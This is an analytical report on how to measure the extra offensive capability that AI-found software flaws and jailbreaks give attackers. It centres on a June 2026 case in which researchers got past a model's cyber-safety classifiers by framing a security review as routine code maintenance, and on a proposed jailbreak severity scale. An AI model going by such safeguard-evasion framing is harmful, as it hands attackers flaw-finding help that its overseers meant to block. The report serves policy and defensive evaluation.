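# Measuring the offensive uplift of software vulnerabilities found by AI

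## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the meaning of uplift

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. AI models now find these flaws in large numbers, which helps both programmers who want to fix software and criminals who want to break into it. Developers of the strongest models therefore add safeguards that block some kinds of security work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. How much harm a jailbreak adds depends on what attackers could have found and used without it, which is hard to measure. The lack of a measure already matters for policy. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic concluded from the episode that the AI industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026).

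### The life of one flaw

A recently discovered flaw in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, shows the usual course of events. *CVE-2026-31431* (Nandi, 2026) traces the flaw to a 2017 change that sped up part of the kernel, the core of the system, but introduced a logic error. The error let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Nobody reported it for nine years. Then Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it with an AI tool that analyses source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Theori named it Copy Fail. A security alert from UCLA (2026) lists the main dates.

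| Date | Event | Who could attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The error enters the kernel | Anyone who found it and kept quiet |
| 23 March 2026 | Theori reports it to the kernel's security team | Also anyone who heard of the report |
| 1 April | Developers add a fix to the kernel's source code | Also anyone who read the fix and saw what it repaired |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE number | No change |
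| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw with a working exploit | Anyone with an account on an unpatched machine |
| 30 April | First reports of real attacks | No change |

A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign these identifiers and should not give one to a bug that doesn't affect security. The rules let each organisation set its own policy on secrecy. Commonly, the finder tells the supplier first, and both keep the flaw secret while the supplier prepares a fix, an arrangement called an embargo.

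An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the system's owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its public disclosure, and an n-day is one they exploit afterwards. Copy Fail is an n-day on the public record, because the first reported attacks came a day after disclosure. Headlines called it a zero-day in the looser sense of a flaw nobody had known about. An attacker who found it in 2021 and stayed silent would have had a zero-day for five years, and the public record might look the same.

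The embargo protects users only while the flaw stays secret, and AI makes it harder to keep secret. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blogger whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that in October 2026, details of an AI-discovered flaw in the web programming language PHP leaked while researchers were still rushing to patch it, and attempted exploits surged.

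Disclosure then starts a second race, between attackers and the people who install patches. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw against unpatched systems. CyberScoop reported that the major Linux distributions had patches out before Theori published, but a patch protects only the systems where someone has installed it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

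### From a flaw to an attack

Finding a flaw, building an exploit and carrying out an attack are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Theori published a simple exploit for Copy Fail, but that exploit alone could not get an attacker into a network. The attacker first needed an account on the machine, obtained through a stolen password or another flaw.

Security analysts describe an attack as a chain of stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version with seven: studying the target, preparing the weapon, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing malware that persists, controlling it remotely, and achieving the attacker's goal. Every stage that an attack requires must succeed, so the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of each stage's probability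 of success given that the earlier ones succeeded (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

A model's help increases an attacker's chance of success most at the step the attacker is most likely to fail. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 20% chance of turning it into a working exploit, and a 50% chance of completing the rest of the attack. The attack succeeds 5% of the time. A model that always supplies the flaw raises this to 10%. A model that always supplies the exploit, but doesn't help find the flaw, raises it to 25%.

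Finding flaws has probably not been the main constraint for many attackers. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labour and exploit development limit the number of attacks, and that more vulnerabilities are available than attackers can exploit. They cite earlier research in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. That research predates current models, which may shorten the work considerably.

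Anthropic made the same distinction in its safeguards for Fable 5. The company blocks requests to build exploits. Because defenders depend on searching for flaws, it tries to block only what it calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic concedes that the distinction is not clean, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself.

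### What AI adds to older search tools

Attackers and defenders both had automated tools long before language models. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for dangerous patterns, such as untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation. A scanner checks systems for weaknesses, mostly ones already catalogued. Free exploit frameworks such as Metasploit package known attacks for reuse.

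All of these work best on flaws with a recognisable signature. A logic flaw has none, because the program runs without error and does what the code tells it to. The mistake is in what the programmer allowed. Copy Fail was a logic flaw, and Google described another in May 2026, after discovering a criminal group's plan for mass exploitation and working with the supplier to disclose the flaw. The product's login checks had a built-in exception that contradicted them. According to The Next Web, scanners and fuzzers miss flaws of this kind, whereas a language model can read the code, infer what the developer intended and detect the contradiction.

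The Google case also marks a change in what analysts see attackers doing. A year earlier, according to SC Media, Google's threat analysts had concluded that state-sponsored hackers got "productivity gains" from AI but no "novel capabilities". Still, a good human code reviewer might catch a flaw that every fuzzer misses, so older tools are only part of the baseline for judging a model.

### Uplift and marginal risk

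Offensive uplift is what a tool lets an attacker do beyond what the attacker could already do. For a particular attacker and a particular task, it can take the form of a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline alone)

The baseline for uplift is the set of tools, models and public information that the attacker is assumed to have already. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) applies uplift to single answers from a model. It considers how much an answer raises the attacker's chance of completing an offensive action, together with the harm that the action would do.

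Marginal risk is the risk with a given model available, minus the risk without it. Anterola and colleagues write it as a sum over types of attack:

marginal risk = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Uplift is defined for one attacker, and marginal risk for society as a whole. If an attacker gains a lot of uplift but never attacks, the risk does not change. Defenders may also use the same model to find and fix the flaw first.

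Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the concept its fullest early treatment. They ask an analyst to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the uncertainties. They applied this procedure to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had successfully used one for this purpose. The procedure does not depend on that judgement, which dates from February 2024 and rests on models far weaker than today's.

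Most of the disagreement in practice is about the baseline. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, excludes a model that is only a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Whether a model fits that description depends on which tools count. Almost any current model gives uplift over a search engine, but it may give none over a rival model of equal strength. If rival models are the baseline, five companies that release equally dangerous models can each truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the total risk climbs. Some safety policies name no baseline. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's thresholds describe only what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk specifies a comparison without generative AI.

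The baseline also changes over time. A jailbroken model that produced Copy Fail in February 2026 would have given an attacker control of most Linux machines on which he had an account. The same output in May would have given him only what Theori had already published.

### Three kinds of uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three ways AI can strengthen attackers. Capability uplift gives people a skill they lacked, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift lets attackers do what they already could, but faster or against more targets. Finally, autonomous systems can carry out stages of an attack with little or no human direction. Some papers, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), use "uplift" only for help to a human and treat autonomy as a separate route to harm.

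Each kind of uplift requires different evidence. To show capability uplift, a tester needs a task that the attacker fails with the baseline and completes with the model. Testers usually run a controlled trial in which one group uses the model and another uses ordinary resources such as search engines. Throughput uplift is measured in hours, costs and numbers of targets, so a test that records only success or failure can't detect it. If a rival tool would have rediscovered the same flaw three months later, the model gave the attacker a three-month head start but no new ability.

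Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, on 50 security challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones, and they concluded that AI then mainly added speed and scale. Models have since become more autonomous. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs models against simulated networks, and found that the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still rising at the largest computing budget it allowed. The model failed to complete a simulation built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Simulated networks also often lack defenders who would notice an intruder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls strong results in isolated hacking exercises necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world uplift.

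### Why a count of flaws does not measure uplift

Suppose two attackers each get the same list of ten flaws from a jailbroken model. The first, who runs a well-staffed criminal group, already had nine of them, and the second had none. The count is ten in both cases, but the model gave the first attacker one new flaw and the second attacker ten.

Even those figures need correcting. Perhaps seven of the ten flaws could be found with a free fuzzer or an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The second attacker could have found those seven in a few days, so the jailbreak gave him only three flaws and saved him a few days' work. The first attacker's smaller gain may still be more dangerous, because he employs people who can build exploits. If the tenth flaw gives access to a product that the other nine do not affect, he may do more damage with it than someone who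 has all ten but cannot use any of them. If the nine already give access to the same product, the tenth adds almost nothing until defenders patch the others.

Real counts have the same weakness. CyberScoop reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, and evidence of real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. That was about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. The low rate does not prove that the uplift is small either, since the 14 exclude any flaws that attackers used without being detected.

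To get from a list of flaws to an estimate of added risk, the evidence has to answer four questions.

1. Would someone have found the flaw anyway, and how soon? An attacker gains nothing lasting from a flaw that he, or a tool he already has, would have turned up the same week.
2. Can an attacker turn it into a working attack? Some flaws resist exploitation, and others need a foothold that the attacker does not have.
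3. Will anyone use it? Attackers have limited time and usually more flaws than they can exploit.
4. How many systems are still unpatched by then? The same exploit can be devastating on the day of disclosure and nearly useless once most owners have installed the fix.

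## The Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that work on cyber defence. Both run on the same underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks like dangerous security work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had rated Opus 4.8 "generally much less capable" at security work than Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. A jailbreak that gave users access to that full difference in capability would matter a great deal.

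Before launch, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to break the safeguards in a public bounty programme, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They found two jailbreaks that worked on particular simple tasks, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested the safeguards before launch, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

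### From release to recall

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the safeguards within two days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it remained unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative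 or at the White House's request.

At about 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

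Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers tested

Amazon has not published its report. Outsiders know of its contents from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic gave a copy for an outside opinion. She described the design in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code containing flaws that already had CVE numbers, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but did much the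 same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary code maintenance. With further manual work, the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the patches.

Anthropic's two accounts differ slightly. The *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention an exploit. By 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris mentions only the test scripts. The exploit code and the test scripts may well be the same thing, because a common way to check that a patch works is to try the attack it should stop.

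These flaws gave attackers little that was new, because the CVE flaws were already public and the planted ones existed only in the researchers' own code. The planted flaws are better evidence of the model's ability to search unfamiliar code, since it may have recognised the CVE flaws from its training data. That ability was the main concern, because someone could use the same bypass to search other software.

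### Anthropic's comparison test

Anthropic answered the report by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model the company tried succeeded on the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. The company had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

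If these results are right, the uplift from the reported outputs was close to zero, because an attacker could have obtained the same flaws or exploit from a model already on the market, in some cases a cheap one. Anthropic later built the same kind of comparison into CJS, the scale it proposed for rating jailbreaks.

Anthropic published few details of the test, however. It did not report the number of flaws, how many attempts each model needed, or how many false alarms came with the correct answers. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth, after many wrong leads. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, at a time when its two newest products were offline and it needed this result. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, issued the same day, offers weak corroboration. In it, Amazon's cloud security chief,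 Amy Herzog, praised the transparency of Anthropic's post and did not dispute the comparison. A rediscovery test run by a party with no stake in the result would be much better evidence.

### Why officials saw a threat

The officials were more concerned about the model behind the safeguards than about the flaws in the report. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks considered a bypass of that barrier serious. Another official told Axios that rival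 models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

Much of this argument rests on Anthropic's claims. The company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, and when it announced Fable 5's return, it still described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. If only the safeguards kept the public from using those skills, a breach in the first week was a reason for alarm.

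One breach of the classifiers is weak evidence of general access to the model's abilities. Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. A user who gets past them at one point may therefore reach only harmless work, while the classifiers still block requests for serious exploits. Anthropic said the Amazon technique fell within that margin and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The one exploit demonstration does not fit this description well, because the safeguards are supposed to stop exploit building. But Haiku 4.5 could match the demonstration, so it is poor evidence that anyone had reached the strongest abilities of Mythos 5.

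Later reporting suggests that the Amazon finding was only part of the government's reasoning. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

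The formal documents do little to settle the matter. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did cite a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, including Russia and China, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain those uses. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. Diversion is an export-control term for goods reaching people the law is meant to exclude, so it concerns who gets the model rather than how much the model would add to what they already have.

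Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. An unnamed official had already told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem became apparent (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Neither official gave any results. Officials may therefore have had better evidence than the Amazon report, but nobody outside government can assess it.

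### Two readings from outside experts

Moussouris concluded that the report showed no real breach. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought a model that could not help with that would be of little use to them. She helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in an international export-control agreement and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She has relevant experience, then, but Anthropic chose her to read the report.

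Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor (2026), qualified Moussouris's argument by noting that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same technique to find flaws in someone else's code. He agreed that the bypass, as she described it, had not unlocked the ability that made Mythos notable, which was chaining several flaws into a complete attack without human help. A task's uplift depends on what other models can do, not on whether the task is defensive.

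Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter, which about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". They argued that commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

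The signatories work with these tools daily, so their opinion of the baseline deserves weight. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so the letter is evidence about the general state of AI models, not about Amazon's results. The letter's wider claim that Mythos is "not uniquely good" also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is the best model at this work. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attack ranges. The letter's claim is plausible for the flaws in the Amazon report but much harder to accept for everything Mythos can do.

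### The repair, and what CAISI thought of it

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. The 99% figure does not cover variants of the technique. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was apparently wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders.

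There are two second-hand accounts of CAISI's view. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to more fixes. Both accounts can be true, since a strong system can have a hole that the first patch fails to close. The strength of the safeguards determines how often an attacker gets through, but not how much he gains when he does.

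### How far the result extends

The case supports, with fair confidence, the narrow conclusion that other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. It does not show that they could find everything the bypass might have found, because the flaws were not a representative sample. The researchers picked them, and some were already public.

Even if the sample had been random and had contained ten flaws, all within reach of other models, up to 26% of the flaws that the bypass could find might still be beyond those models, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the share were 26%, a random sample of ten would contain only flaws within their reach about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With thirty flaws, the limit falls to about 10%.

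The tasks were also too easy to separate the models. A test that Haiku 4.5 passes cannot show whether a jailbroken Fable 5 would perform like Opus 4.8 or like Mythos 5, which was the point in dispute. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all miss, in code that none of these models saw in training, and count how many Fable 5 finds with the bypass applied. If it found none, Anthropic's description of the bypass would look right. If it found most of them, the officials would have had good reason to act, even if the flaws in the report were trivial. Anthropic's post does not describe a test like this.

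CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for such incidents. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry. The comparison would then not rely on the company whose product is in question, or on a rival or an investor publishing its report.

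## Rating a jailbreak against what attackers already have

Anthropic based its defence of Fable 5 on a comparison with other models, and in July 2026 it built that comparison into a draft rating scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale has five levels, from none (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. It wants developers to use the scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and to describe the risk to governments in consistent terms. The precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

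### How the score is built

A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the attacker gets, and the other two describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
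| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Public already, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

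Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak whose output would help a veteran hacker, but which takes a prompting specialist weeks to reproduce, scores high for gain and low for ease.

A jailbreak also gives an attacker less when the model's output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model reports forty flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the two, and the model was supposed to replace that expert.

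The rater then adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. With G for capability gain, B for breadth, W for ease of weaponization and D for discoverability, the rules are:

initial level = 0, if G = 0

initial level = the band that contains G + B + W + D, if G > 0

final level ≥ initial level

The first rule ends the scoring as soon as a rater finds no capability gain. Without it, a jailbreak that is public, works on the first prompt and covers many tasks could score high while producing only textbook material. SecurityBrief UK describes two of Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that unlocks many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a tutorial-level SQL injection, an old and well-documented way of attacking databases, rated CJS-0.

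The bounty programme 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and rates them from 0 to 10 without considering what attackers already have. The score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* is a weighted sum of four things: how many vendors the technique affects, how many models it affects, how easily it adapts to other forbidden subjects, and how good the output is. It measures how badly the safeguards failed, which a developer needs to know, but a technique could score well and give criminals nothing new.

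Based on Anthropic's own test results, the outputs in the Amazon report would score at or near zero for capability gain. That rating would be only as reliable as the report's sample of flaws, which was small and hand-picked.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the free logging library Log4j, which many Java programs use. The flaw let attackers remotely run their own code on a server, and its disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to patch.

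The example has three entries, and in each someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw at the time, so the jailbreak rates as serious. The third uses a present-day model, and the baseline has changed because Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

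That is the right answer for uplift in finding the flaw, but it depends on two assumptions. The first, that nobody else could have found Log4Shell in 2021, is false, because a security researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it that November without a jailbroken model. The baseline in the CJS draft includes tools and public resources but not people. The jailbreak might only have saved time for an attacker who employs researchers that good, but it would have given an attacker without them the flaw itself, so a single score for gain can't describe both.

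The other assumption is that finding an old flaw is evidence only about that flaw. A present-day model may recognise Log4Shell from its training data, in which case CJS-0 is fair. But if it worked the flaw out from the code, the same jailbreak might let it find a similar flaw that is still undisclosed, which would rate far higher. A rater therefore needs to test the jailbreak on undisclosed flaws before settling on CJS-0.

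Disclosure also lowers a jailbreak's rating long before the flaw stops being dangerous. A few days after Log4Shell became public, a jailbreak that found it would have given attackers almost nothing new, but a huge number of servers were still vulnerable. CJS rates the jailbreak rather than the flaw, so a low level is no reason to delay a patch.

### Which vulnerability finding counts as high-uplift

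The safeguards on Fable 5 use the same baseline. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It puts "high-uplift vulnerability finding" in the high-risk category, along with exploit development, and aims to block it. The low-risk category includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already identify. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests highly concerning, but its classifiers still block a large share of them as a safety margin.

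The argument is that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. If many available models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it hinders defenders but not attackers. If no other model can find it, the balance changes, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would have a flaw that defenders could not easily find first.

Anthropic's test is whether other widely available models can find the flaw "easily". This is clear at the extremes but hard to apply in between, since a rival model might find the flaw once in fifty tries, or only after someone points it at the right file. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes the flaws it wants to block as very complex ones that typically only top experts can identify. The two tests can give different answers, because a model may find through persistence a flaw that few human experts would notice.

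A classifier also has to decide while the user is waiting. It can look at the request and at Fable 5's output, but it cannot run every rival model on the same code to see whether they find the flaw. It has to rely on signs such as the complexity of the flaw, which go out of date as stronger rivals appear and some high-uplift findings become ordinary. If Anthropic is slow to adjust, the classifier will block defenders from work that attackers can do elsewhere.

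### The marginal-risk framework for open models

The six-step framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed for open models in 2024 is a fuller version of this reasoning. The CJS draft covers only some of the steps.

| Step in the 2024 framework | Nearest equivalent in CJS |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would attack, and how | None; the rater scores a technique, not a particular attacker |
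| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | The baseline for capability gain |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | None |
| 4. Give evidence of the marginal risk | The capability gain score |
| 5. Judge how easily defenders could counter the new risk | Only a reason to raise the level when the developer has no quick fix |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | None; the result is a single level |

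The missing steps matter most when software owners can respond. One jailbreak might find a flaw that an owner can repair in an hour, while another finds a flaw in medical devices that owners can only replace. The two jailbreaks could get the same CJS score, but steps 3 and 5 of the 2024 framework would distinguish them.

A full analysis takes time, though, and Anthropic designed CJS for urgent decisions. In June the company had 90 minutes to respond to the government. In such a case, a rough level that several organisations can agree on in an afternoon may be more useful than a careful report a month later.

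Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection as low, both because they knew of no misuse and because defenders could use AI to find vulnerabilities too. They also found that existing research was insufficient to characterise marginal risk properly across several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. Their low rating therefore partly reflected missing evidence, some of which has since appeared. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in offensive operations.

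OpenAI made a similar comparison for its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as good as possible at hacking exercises, as an attacker with the weights might do, and compared the result with other open and closed models. OpenAI calls this training malicious fine-tuning. Even after it, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger.

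Testing the worst case is a strength, because an attacker can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The comparison with o3 is less informative, because o3 came with safeguards and its maker could cut off abusive users. An attacker who can't get past o3's safeguards gains something from a weaker model that never refuses.

### Who fixes the baseline, and whether it includes jailbroken rivals

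A CJS rating depends on what attackers already have, which Anthropic has described in two different ways. On 30 June it counted "other, weaker AI models" among the widely available tools. The July draft names scanners, fuzzers, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Other AI models still count, because the Log4Shell example assumes that no other "tool or model" could find the flaw. Neither description specifies whether a rival model counts with its safeguards on or with them broken, as a determined attacker would use it.

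The difference could be large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a test of how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in this test, although AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

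An attacker with $300 can use a jailbroken Grok or Gemini, so a realistic baseline would include them. But then one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of every other company's models. Leaving jailbroken models out of the baseline would credit a new jailbreak with abilities that an attacker could already buy cheaply.

A rater could avoid the choice by stating a budget and asking what an attacker could have done with it before the jailbreak. That question has a definite answer whether the budget is $300 and a week or $50,000 and three months. If the gain is large at the first budget and small at the second, the jailbreak mostly helps poorly funded attackers, and a single number would hide that. Anthropic's draft includes no budget of this kind.

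The developer of a jailbroken model is usually the first to score the jailbreak, and it has an interest in a low score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a critique published after Anthropic's June announcement, compares this to the way some software vendors maintain their own vulnerability scoring systems. It proposes that an outside body take over the scale, preferably OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance and is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The critique's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

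### The rising baseline

Scoring each model against its rivals, even honestly, can miss the cumulative increase in risk. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the tools of some starting year. Eight developers in turn release models, each of which raises the chance by a quarter over what was available the week before. Each gain looks modest, but after the eighth release the attacker's chance is about 30% (5% × 1.25⁸), six times where it began, and no developer has to answer for the total increase.

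Something similar happened in 2026, though in larger steps. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete exploits on its own. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model with that ability. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

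Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. If they are right, a later jailbreak that unlocks similar abilities in another model adds less than it would have in August, and its CJS score should be lower. Z.ai's release would then have made other companies' safeguards look less important. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep them, so the baseline will not drop again.

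Developers' safety frameworks, which set the capability levels that trigger stronger protection, deal with this in different ways. Their uplift thresholds apply to whole models, not to single jailbreaks.

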